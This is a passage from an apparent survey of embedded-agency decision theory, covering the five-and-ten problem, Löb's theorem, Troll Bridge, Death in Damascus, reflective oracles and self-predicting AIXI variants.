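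The reply also assumes that Alice eventually learns the full list of possibilities. A predictor who chooses what she thinks of can mention the crazy type and leave out others. If the full list also includes ten kinds of normal predictor, she would dare after learning all of it, but she swerves if she hears only of the crazy kind. Being told part of the list can therefore leave her worse off than being told all of it or nothing.

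*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a similar problem in contracts, where one party can make the other aware of new possibilities for its own benefit. The other party then applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of counterpart it cannot rule out. Alice could likewise ask why the predictor wanted her to have this idea, but she would then be drawing conclusions from what he did, and her method was supposed to set such evidence aside.

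An agent might also regret being open-minded. Macé and colleagues say that it could want to become closed-minded if revising its plans took too much computation, if it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or if others treated closed-minded agents differently. For instance, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. Alice could instead reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, which might stop her from committing too early. She would still have to decide what to do when one of them occurred to her.

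## Agents that predict their own choice before making it

An agent that knows its own program can predict its own choice, and this can lead it to choose badly even when the problem doesn't depend on what anyone else might do, as Alice's did on the other driver. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* describes informally how the agent might go wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the five, recalls that it always takes whatever is worth more, concludes that the five must be worth more, and takes it.

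Demski and Garrabrant make this precise with two short programs, an agent and a world, that can refer to each other's code. The world gives the agent 5 if it takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets x, and if it takes the ten it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

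This looks safe, but an agent that searches for long enough takes the five. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then I will find a proof of it and take the five.
3. Taking the five pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I will not take the ten. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the ten I get 0" is true as well.
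5. So if P is provable, P is true.

P is provable because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The agent has just proved the quoted statement, so it can prove P. It finds the proof and takes the five. P is then true, so the agent has made no logical error, and further thought will not change its mind.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P. This is surprising because one would expect a reliable system to accept that statement for every P. The proof uses a sentence L, which states "if L is provable, then P is true". If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove that if L is provable, then P is provable and therefore,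 by the theorem's assumption, true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L, and P follows. The argument needs only three conditions on provability, which the logic text *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out and ordinary arithmetic meets. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for agents with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show that programs able to write proofs about each other can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

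### Keeping the agent from knowing its choice

The bad argument works because the agent can prove that it will not take the ten. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule to prevent this, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks each act for a proof that it will not perform that act. If it finds one, it performs the act immediately. That would make the proof wrong, so as long as the agent's mathematics is sound, no such proof exists.

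The order in which the agent searches can have the same effect. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies idealized agents that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tries 5 first for taking the five and 0 first for taking the ten. If it could prove that it won't take the ten, it would record 0 for the ten and take the five. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it won't take the ten, so it takes the five. If it instead tries the highest payoff first for both acts, a proof that it won't take the ten would make it record the highest payoff for the ten and take the ten, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen shows that only starting every search with the highest payoff guarantees these agents the best result.

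A drawback is that the agent undermines its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen adds that it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its code would keep such a rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent could take any act to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only ensure that every act has an infinitesimal probability. An alternative, trying short proofs first, works when the payoffs are easy to calculate, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the bad proof may be the shortest in a world that is harder to predict.

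Keeping every probability above zero ensures that P(S | A) is well defined, but not that it is sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and likely to do other harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to end badly, and keeps going left for that reason alone.

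The agent could learn what its acts lead to by occasionally choosing at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why an agent whose beliefs come from a market in unproved sentences might need to. A trader with most of the market's money can offer absurd bets on what happens if the agent takes the ten. Because of those bets the agent takes the five, the bets are cancelled, and the trader loses nothing. If the agent takes each bill at random some small fraction of the time, the trader does lose money, and the agent learns to take the ten. (Commenters note that a market that gave proved statements probability one would also solve this example, but not cases where the agent cannot prove its payoffs in time.)

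An agent that explores at random over many decisions will sometimes do something disastrous. It also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who steals on a random impulse may do well because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it, but one who steals as a matter of policy will not get the job. In Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent also receives a large reward if a predictor with the same beliefs predicts that it will take the five. When the agent explores, its choice has no effect on the prediction, so the ten always looks 5 dollars better. The agent learns to take the ten and misses the large reward.

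### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's Troll Bridge, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, is a case in which these precautions fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with −10, if the agent crosses and its mathematics is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever act it can prove has the best payoff, and stays if there is a tie. Let Q be "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons:

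1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that I cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays something better than −10.
3. My mathematics then proves two different payoffs for crossing. Since I do cross, and it can prove that too, it contradicts itself.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true.

By Löb's theorem, Q is provable, and the agent stays. This choice is defensible. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. But the agent has concluded that the bridge would certainly explode if it crossed, when it should only be unsure.

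The mistake is clearer in an agent that weighs probabilities. It takes the act with the higher expected payoff, with one exception: if it ever assigns crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this exception. If the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, then crossing has the lower expected payoff, so the agent could cross only because of the exception, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this conditional argument into an unconditional proof that crossing has a payoff of −10. The agent therefore doesn't cross, even if the explosion would cost it only a millionth of a dollar and it is almost sure that the exception will never apply. Random exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent built on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, then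 find the proof and stop.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the original mathematical form of the problem. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that if one consequence of an act has a much shorter proof than its opposite, then that consequence is what would happen if the agent performed the act. In the counterexample, a short proof shows that the risky act doesn't yield 10. Any proof that it does yield 10 must be too long for the agent to find, since the agent would perform the act as soon as it found one. The conjecture therefore wrongly implies that the act wouldn't yield 10. The post calls the short proof "causally backwards" because it starts from the act and infers a flaw in the reasoning that led to it. A chess player would make the same mistake if she saw a queen sacrifice that forced checkmate in four moves but rejected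 it, reasoning that only weak players sacrifice their queens and a weak player would bungle the rest.

The troll problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but it matters because the rule that protects an agent from the five-and-ten argument also exposes it to this problem. Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, which is more common.

### Death in Damascus

In these two problems, the agent's prediction about itself comes true because the agent believes it. A prediction can also undermine itself, as in a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. Levinstein and Soares use a version in which she values her life at $1,000 and can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts perfectly, chose his city yesterday and cannot change it. She dies if they are in the same city tomorrow.

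| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Let p be her probability that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong, p is also her probability that he is in Damascus. If she follows CDT, she holds his location fixed while she compares her acts:

EU(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − p)

EU(flee) = 1,000 × p − 1

The more she expects to stay, the better fleeing looks, and the reverse. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce deal with this using a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. The traveller calculates her expected utilities, becomes somewhat more confident that she will do whatever looks better, adjusts her beliefs about Death to match, and calculates again. If she starts out 90 per cent sure that she will stay, her deliberation might go like this:

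| Probability of staying | EU(stay) | EU(flee) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 599 |
| 0.4 | 600 | 399 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

At 0.6 fleeing still looks better, so she becomes more inclined to flee. At 0.4 it looks worse, and she becomes less inclined to. She settles at 0.5005, where the two acts seem equally good and she learns nothing new by thinking about her own inclinations.

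Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, seeks a decision theory on which a rational person never foresees regretting her decision. He argues that EDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, because an EDT agent takes one box even though she knows that taking both will look better once she sees what the boxes hold, whatever that is. CDT passes, but Arntzenius accepts that its instability in cases like Death in Damascus is a problem, and he adds deliberation to solve it.

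Joyce argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that CDT needed no repair, because it always required agents to use all the free information they have before they choose, including information about which way they are leaning. He is responding to the philosopher Andy Egan, who had offered cases like Psychopath Button, in which an agent can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button but is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that he is 95 per cent likely to be one if he presses and certainly not one if he refrains. While he thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of pressing, pressing seems to be worth about 9. But as he becomes more inclined to press, he thinks it more likely that he is a psychopath, and he settles at a probability of pressing of just under 10 per cent. According to Joyce,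 Egan's mistake was to make the agent choose before reaching that point.

It is less clear what the traveller should do when she reaches the balance point. Levinstein and Soares report that Joyce permits her to go to either city, while Arntzenius takes the theory to settle only what she should believe. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, reads Arntzenius as recommending a "mixed" decision, objects that this often relies on a miscalculation of expected utility, and tentatively sides with Joyce. Schwarz objects to the whole approach. Suppose Death is right only 60 per cent of the time, but his sister will kill the traveller at once for ending up undecided. The traveller should surely pick a city, yet whichever she picks, the other will then look better. Schwarz wants decision theory to work as instructions for building an ideal agent, which should also cover this case.

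### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Levinstein and Soares ask why the traveller should ever pay a dollar to die in Aleppo when she knows she will die wherever she goes. For an FDT agent, Death's prediction varies with the output of her decision procedure, so he will be in whichever city she chooses. Staying is then worth 0 and fleeing −1, so she stays.

Arif Ahmed describes a case with more at stake. Travel is now free, but for a dollar the traveller can buy a truly random coin, which Death cannot predict, and use it to choose her city. The coin gives her an even chance of living, so buying it is worth 499, while without it she is sure to die. Yet under CDT she should not buy it, because whatever she believes about where Death is, one of the two cities has a causal expected utility of at least 500.

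The blog post *Dicing with death* replies that a CDT agent ends her deliberation exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to toss the coin, so something else must break the tie. If Death can't predict the tie-breaker, she gets the coin's benefit for free and is right not to buy it. But Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can predict everything except the coin, so the reply fails in their case.

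They also describe a case in which CDT rejects the best act outright. The traveller can also climb Mount Olympus, where dying is worth 500 because she talks to the gods, and surviving is worth −1. Both cities are better than the mountain for any fixed location of Death, so a CDT agent goes to a city and gets 0. An FDT agent climbs the mountain and gets 500.

EDT agrees with FDT in all three cases. Levinstein and Soares reject EDT because of another example, XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding 1,000 dollars if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites, only when such letters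 arrive, so an FDT agent refuses.

FDT gets these results by supposing that a procedure has an output it does not have, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there is no full theory of such suppositions. They consider the right answers obvious in their own cases, but the answer to the five-and-ten problem is just as obvious to an onlooker, and the difficulty there was writing a program that reached it. FDT also lacks a method for telling which predictions depend on the agent's procedure. On Levinstein and Soares's account, a reliable appointment book that lists the traveller's location depends on the traveller's procedure, but a prediction based only on eye colour does not, even if blue-eyed people nearly always take both boxes. An agent that sees only a long record of correct predictions may be unable to tell which kind of prediction it faces.

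### Probabilities for one's own acts

The traveller began deliberating with a probability of 90 per cent that she would stay. Isaac Levi thinks a deliberating agent has no such probability, partly because she would have no use for it, an argument he shares with Wolfgang Spohn. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains their argument with someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and thinks he will probably stay there. This prediction can't be a reason to get up, because if it persuaded him to do so he would no longer believe it. Nor is it a reason to stay, because he regards the choice as his and can make the prediction false.

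Levi and Spohn also argue from betting. If probabilities are betting rates, someone's probability for getting up should be the highest price she would pay for a ticket that wins if she gets up, divided by the prize. Suppose staying in bed is worth 10 dollars to her. She would pay nothing for a ticket with a 1-dollar prize, since she would stay in bed. For a 20-dollar prize she would pay up to 10 dollars and get up, and for a 100-dollar prize, up to 90. Her betting rate is therefore 0, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the prize, and reflects only how much she must gain to get up.

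Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended act probabilities against these arguments, as Joyce has. One reply to the betting argument is that the ticket gives her a new reason to get up, and so may change the confidence it is meant to measure. Bets would then measure her confidence poorly, but she may still have some. The argument about usefulness is weaker in the Damascus case than in the case of getting out of bed. The traveller's leanings are her best evidence about where Death is, and a CDT agent without a probability for staying has none for Death's location either, so it can't calculate the value of either act.

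White thinks the argument about usefulness is sound but covers only the choice the agent is making now. Knowing that you will say something cruel if you call your mother can be a good reason not to call. But White thinks people should not use their expected failings to get something they would otherwise have to give up. Someone could skip the call to spare his mother's feelings, for example, but should not use his temper as an excuse to go to the cinema.

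Demski and Garrabrant observe that a perfect reasoner that knows its own source code can deduce its action and so must give it probability one. Levi's rule would protect such an agent from the five-and-ten argument, but an embedded agent's design has to enforce the rule. Playing chicken with the universe is one attempt to do this.

### Control without counterfactuals

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, seeks a middle position between Levi's side and Joyce's, starting from two requirements. First, the agent should model all of its own reasoning and take the same attitudes toward facts about itself as toward any other facts. Second, the model should contain only what the agent thinks might be true.

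The second requirement is the reason to do without counterfactuals. The traveller survives in two of the four entries in the Damascus table. If she is certain that Death predicts perfectly, she thinks that neither can happen, so neither belongs in her model. The remaining payoffs are 0 for staying and −1 for fleeing, so she stays without considering what would have happened otherwise.

Herrmann argues that Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard form of EDT, meets this requirement because it uses only the agent's own probabilities and utilities. But Jeffrey's theory doesn't explain how the agent identifies its options. It assigns a probability and a desirability to both "I take an umbrella" and "it rains", but doesn't specify that the agent can choose the first and not the second.

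Herrmann proposes that an agent takes itself to control something when the probability it assigns to that thing tracks how desirable it finds it. If the agent came to prefer taking an umbrella to leaving it behind, it would expect to take it, whereas wanting rain would not make it expect rain. Herrmann gives a strict form of this condition for complete control, and weaker forms for trying to do something and for acts that succeed only with some probability. The agent can therefore have probabilities for its own acts, as Joyce holds, but they differ from its other probabilities in how they depend on what it wants.

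However, tracking may not be enough for control. Once the homeowner in XOR Blackmail receives her letter, she is certain that she has termites if and only if she refuses to pay. "I have termites" and "I refuse" then have the same probability and desirability, so if one tracks, the other does too. If tracking were enough, she would have to regard the termites as under her control.

The account also requires the agent to be uncertain about what it will do, because its alternatives are the possibilities it has not ruled out. Herrmann considers ideally rational agents and sets aside limits on their reasoning. But an ideal reasoner that knew its own code would rule out every act but one, and then could not assign a desirability to the others. The agent must therefore be unable to deduce its choice, either because its reasoning is limited or because its design prevents the deduction.

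## Universal predictors that include themselves in their model

An agent that can't deduce its next choice can still learn from experience how it tends to choose. But it can only learn this if its prior allows for an agent like itself. The prior of AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, covers every computable environment but not AIXI itself. Several researchers have tried to fill this gap.

### What AIXI cannot predict

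For AIXI, an environment is a program that receives the agent's action at each step and returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Every environment has some prior weight. If its shortest description is K bits long, the weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. To predict the next percept, AIXI averages over all the environments:

P(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action under consideration, e is the next percept, ν is an environment, and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after the agent has conditioned on h. AIXI then considers every possible course of events, assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

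AIXI can learn because of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the true environment any positive weight, a condition called a grain of truth. The agent's expected total error is also at most the negative logarithm of that weight. For example, if the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1024, the expected total error is at most 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

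No computer program can make the same predictions as AIXI. If one could, a computable environment could run it and always return whichever of two percepts it gave the lower probability. AIXI would then assign the actual percept a probability of at most one half at every step, even though it is supposed to learn computable environments. Hutter's class of environments is slightly wider than the computable ones and includes AIXI's predictor, but it doesn't include AIXI's choices, which are harder to compute. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, AIXI's prior therefore excludes a world with a second AIXI in it, and the convergence theorem does not apply there.

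### Putting actions into the prior

A simple remedy is to have the agent predict its actions instead of treating them as inputs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent they call joint AIXI. Its prior covers programs that generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's own actions are evidence about which program it is part of. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that this approach would fail.

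No program in Joint AIXI's prior can compute its choices, so its actions still come from outside the prior. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their test environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the percept repeats its choice. A person or AIXI would notice this within a few steps, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint predictor never settles on the rule. Its probability for the correct percept repeatedly falls below some fixed level less than one, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks to zero. This happens because each action shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it, whether or not those programs are right about percepts.

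Their positive result depends on rescaling the agent's probabilities. Some programs in the prior stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. If the agent rescales them to add up to one at every step, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself, so they haven't shown that it behaves badly when it makes its own choices.

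### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano had found a different way around the problem in 2015. They give every program access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether some program's probability of producing a given output is above a given fraction p. The program in question may consult the same oracle, and may even be the one asking. The oracle follows these rules:

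- if the probability is above p, it says yes;
- if the probability is below p, it says no;
- if the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any chance of saying yes.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents contradictions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* with a program designed to make the oracle wrong. The program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing A is above one half, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program prints A with probability 1 − r.

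- If r is below 1/2, A is more likely than not, so the oracle must always say yes and r must be 1.
- If r is above 1/2, A is less likely than not, so the oracle must always say no and r must be 0.
- If r is 1/2, the probability of A is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

So r has to be 1/2. If the program checked whether its probability of printing A was above 30 per cent, the oracle would have to return "yes" 70 per cent of the time. An oracle that never randomized would have no consistent answer to either query.

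A program can use the oracle to estimate any probability to any precision by testing it against 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It can't always find the exact value, because the oracle's answer may be random when the probability equals the threshold being tested. If a program never prints anything, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs, so no rescaling is needed.

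Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can follow these rules for every program at once, but their proof did not show how to construct one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's behaviour, although nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

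### A grain of truth for several players

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the grain of truth problem in 1993, for players who learn about each other while repeating a game. Each player has a list of strategies that the other might be using, and plays the best response to their beliefs about which one it is. For the players to learn to predict each other, each one's actual strategy must be on the other's list. Adding a missing strategy to one player's list changes that player's beliefs and so may change their best response, which then has to be on the other player's list. The problem is to find a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other player is using.

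It is easy to find small lists of strategies that contain a best response to any beliefs about which listed strategies the other players use. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such list consists of strategies that cooperate until some round, or until another player defects, and then defect forever. But a player who considers only these strategies has ruled out nearly everything that an opponent might do.

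Reflective oracles provide a much longer list, which consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all computable strategies. It also includes best responses, because of a neat use of the oracle. Suppose a player has two actions, worth V₁ and V₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary program that can only approximate these values may never be able to tell a tie from a tiny difference. The player instead constructs a program that prints "first" with probability

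½ × (1 + V₁ − V₂)

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If the first action is better the oracle says yes, and if the second is better it says no. If they are equally good the oracle may say either, and the player loses nothing.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used oracles this way to construct the first large class of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which the players know the game, repeat it forever and see each other's actions. If each player starts with a suitable prior over the whole class and always plays a best response, their play eventually approximates a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care little about future rounds come to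 choose each side about half the time. Bayesian theory doesn't require them to randomize, but the oracle does it for them when the two sides are exactly equally good.

These exact ties look fragile. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that ties almost never occur if one adds a small random amount to each payoff. Without ties, the players have no reason to randomize, so they fail either to predict each other or to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theorem does not allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create a tie. This answers the objection mathematically, but the ties then depend on how the oracle completes the beliefs.

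A Bayesian player that doesn't know the game may avoid exploring because it thinks exploration is too dangerous. In this setting, the guarantee covers players who use Thompson sampling. They pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. Their play gets ever closer to a best response in any computable game, even if they start out unaware that other players exist.

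All these results require the players to share one oracle. Suppose two players want to make the same choice, A or B, and each uses an oracle to find the other's more likely choice, then copies it. An oracle can consistently predict that both choose A, or that both choose B. If one player uses an oracle of the first kind and the other uses one of the second kind, they fail to match, so their coordination depends on sharing an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for players in general, but think it sensible for an agent predicting itself. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might also suit members of a common culture.

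### Beliefs about whole universes

An agent in these games has beliefs about other players but still treats its own strategy as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by giving their embedded Bayesian agent a prior over universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. After acting, the agent updates on its action as well as on what it observes. It also predicts an action's consequences by conditioning on the action, as EDT does, so an action can be evidence about which universe the agent inhabits.

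Meulemans and colleagues prove a version of the 1962 theorem for such an agent. If its prior gives positive weight to the true universe, the agent learns to predict both its percepts and its own actions. This condition is harder to meet than it seems because the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so adding the true universe to the prior may change which universe is true. The agent also needs what they call a grain of uncertainty: it must give every finite history a positive probability, so that it can condition on any action. Including a universe in which everything happens at random in the prior is enough to ensure this.

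To satisfy the first condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle construction to whole universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes containing agents that use that same predictor. Cole Wyeth, discussing this work, placed the inductor halfway between oracle-based prediction and logical induction.

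The agent differs from a dualistic one only if its prior links its own policy to the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between a policy π and an environment ν by

log₂ [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/4 to running a certain program itself and 1/4 to another player running it. If it treats these as independent, the probability that both run the program is 1/16. If it is sure that the two players are copies, the probability is 1/4. This is four times as high, which lowers the upper bound on the agent's total prediction error in that universe by 2 bits. The actual error need not be lower, because the bound may be loose. If the prior contains no such correlations, the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one.

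Links of this kind make cooperation possible. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither has any reason to fear retaliation. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents don't know that they are identical. Let s be an agent's probability that the other player is a copy, and let q be the probability that a player who isn't a copy cooperates. Then

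EU(cooperate) = 2 × (s + (1 − s) × q)

EU(defect) = 1 + 2 × (1 − s) × q

The difference is 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

Since the agents are identical, they make the same choice in every round, which is evidence that they are copies. How strong this evidence can become depends on m, the prior probability that a player who isn't a copy would defect forever against a defector. Suppose both agents start with a 20 per cent chance that the other is a copy. If m is 10 per cent, s rises towards 71 per cent as they defect, and once it passes one half they cooperate from then on. If m is 50 per cent, s never rises above one third, and they defect forever. In general, they come to cooperate only if their initial probability of being copies is above m / (1 + m).

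Identical agents can therefore cooperate or defect, depending on their prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior which favours short descriptions should give copies a high probability, because describing one agent and stating that there are two of it requires a description about half as long as describing two different agents. They also prove that such a prior always links the agent's policy to its environment, though the strength of the link depends on which universal prior the agent has.

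### Equilibria with linked beliefs

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. Two agents that each believe "the other will cooperate if and only if I do" are in such an equilibrium when both cooperate.

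In an infinitely repeated game, embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of this kind. The theorem assumes that each agent knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, and has a prior with both the grain of truth and the grain of uncertainty. If agents see only part of what happens and must learn their payoffs, they converge to a weaker version of the equilibrium, in which they can have different but correlated information.

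But the definition doesn't require the agents to be copies. Two unrelated programs could hold the same beliefs about each other and keep cooperating even if either could have gotten a payoff of 3 by defecting, since they never defect and so never find this out. Meulemans and colleagues' other notion, the embedded equilibrium, evaluates actions that never happen using a common prior over the ways in which agents might be related. This prior comes from outside, for instance from genetic kinship or a designer who makes copies play each other. Agents converge to an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

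One reader described the theory as a mathematically rigorous, embedded form of EDT that is still updateful. Such an agent can cooperate with a copy of itself but refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Sink or swim

The embedded agent described so far predicts its own actions but plans as though it will be free to choose all of them. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, an agent that plans only its next action and predicts the rest. It keeps one set of beliefs about its policy and another about its environment. Catt and colleagues assumed that its actual policy was among those it considered possible, but gave no example in which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues supplied one using reflective oracles.

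Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines this one-step planning with a single prior over actions and percepts, based on a reflective oracle, and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. It is meant for agents that can't always control their own behaviour. One example is a robot that cleans up nuclear sites, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

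Wyeth argues that self-reflective AIXI learns the true value of its actions if a program with the oracle can compute the environment and the malfunctions, and if malfunctions give every action some minimum chance of occurring. Malfunctions then sometimes make the agent take actions it wouldn't have chosen, and it sees the results.

Without such accidents, it may never learn that it can be trusted. In an example suggested by Alex Appel, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10, and drowning 0, so the agent jumps only if it thinks it is more likely to swim than drown. Once in the water it would certainly swim, because that is the better choice. But if it starts out with too little confidence that it would swim, it doesn't jump, so it gets no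 evidence about what it would do.

An agent that planned both steps in advance would jump and swim, but it would also walk into the radioactive room. Wyeth concludes that there seems to be an inherent trade-off between trusting one's plans and being able to learn that they will go wrong.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent in a deterministic environment gets close to the best possible reward if it is sufficiently confident that it is in that environment and will keep following its own decision rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

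Suppose the agent on the island is 99.9 per cent sure that it will follow its rule, and the rule tells it to stay. To evaluate jumping, it conditions on jumping. This eliminates the hypothesis that it follows its rule and leaves only the hypotheses that made up the other 0.1 per cent. If those mostly describe a malfunctioning agent that sinks, jumping looks fatal, so the agent stays, as it expected to. Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example works the same way.

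Wyeth suggests that a "cooperative" kind of oracle might repair the theorem. Wyeth did not announce a repair in the title of any post published over the following year, up to August 2026.

### Unlimited computing power and untested beliefs

No physical agent can consult a reflective oracle. It could approximate a limit-computable one, but it would never know whether its current approximation was good enough to act on. An agent with a reflective oracle would have no use for a calculator and would never have to decide how long to think, so the theory leaves out much of what makes real embedded agents difficult to describe. Wyeth accepts this limitation and asks only how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. He notes that the result could be a "theory of nothing", because anything inside a computationally limited universe is also limited, so there may be no such agents.

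The guarantees also concern what the agent experiences. A prior with a grain of uncertainty gives the agent some prediction for every action, but experience corrects that prediction only if the agent takes the action or learns about its effects in another way. An agent that plans ahead assumes it will carry out its plan, while one that predicts its own actions has to start with enough confidence about what it would do in situations it has never faced.

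Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, separate beliefs about oneself and the environment differ from joint beliefs by at most a constant factor, and he regards the choice between them as little more than a starting bias. The factor matters less and less for predicting what actually happens, but it can permanently change what an agent does. Suppose again that m is 10 per cent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two identical agents that initially assign a 20 per cent probability to being copies eventually cooperate. If they start at 5 per cent, they defect in every round and never see what would happen if one of them cooperated.

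## Irreversible mistakes and the limits of learning

The two agents that start at 5 per cent and defect forever lose out because they never try cooperating. An agent can also lose by trying something it cannot undo. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) describes two worlds in which the agent's first choice settles its whole future. The choice is like one between two doors. Behind one door the agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step, behind the other it gets 0, and it can never leave either. The good door is on the left in the first world and on the right in the second, and the agent cannot tell before choosing which world it is in.

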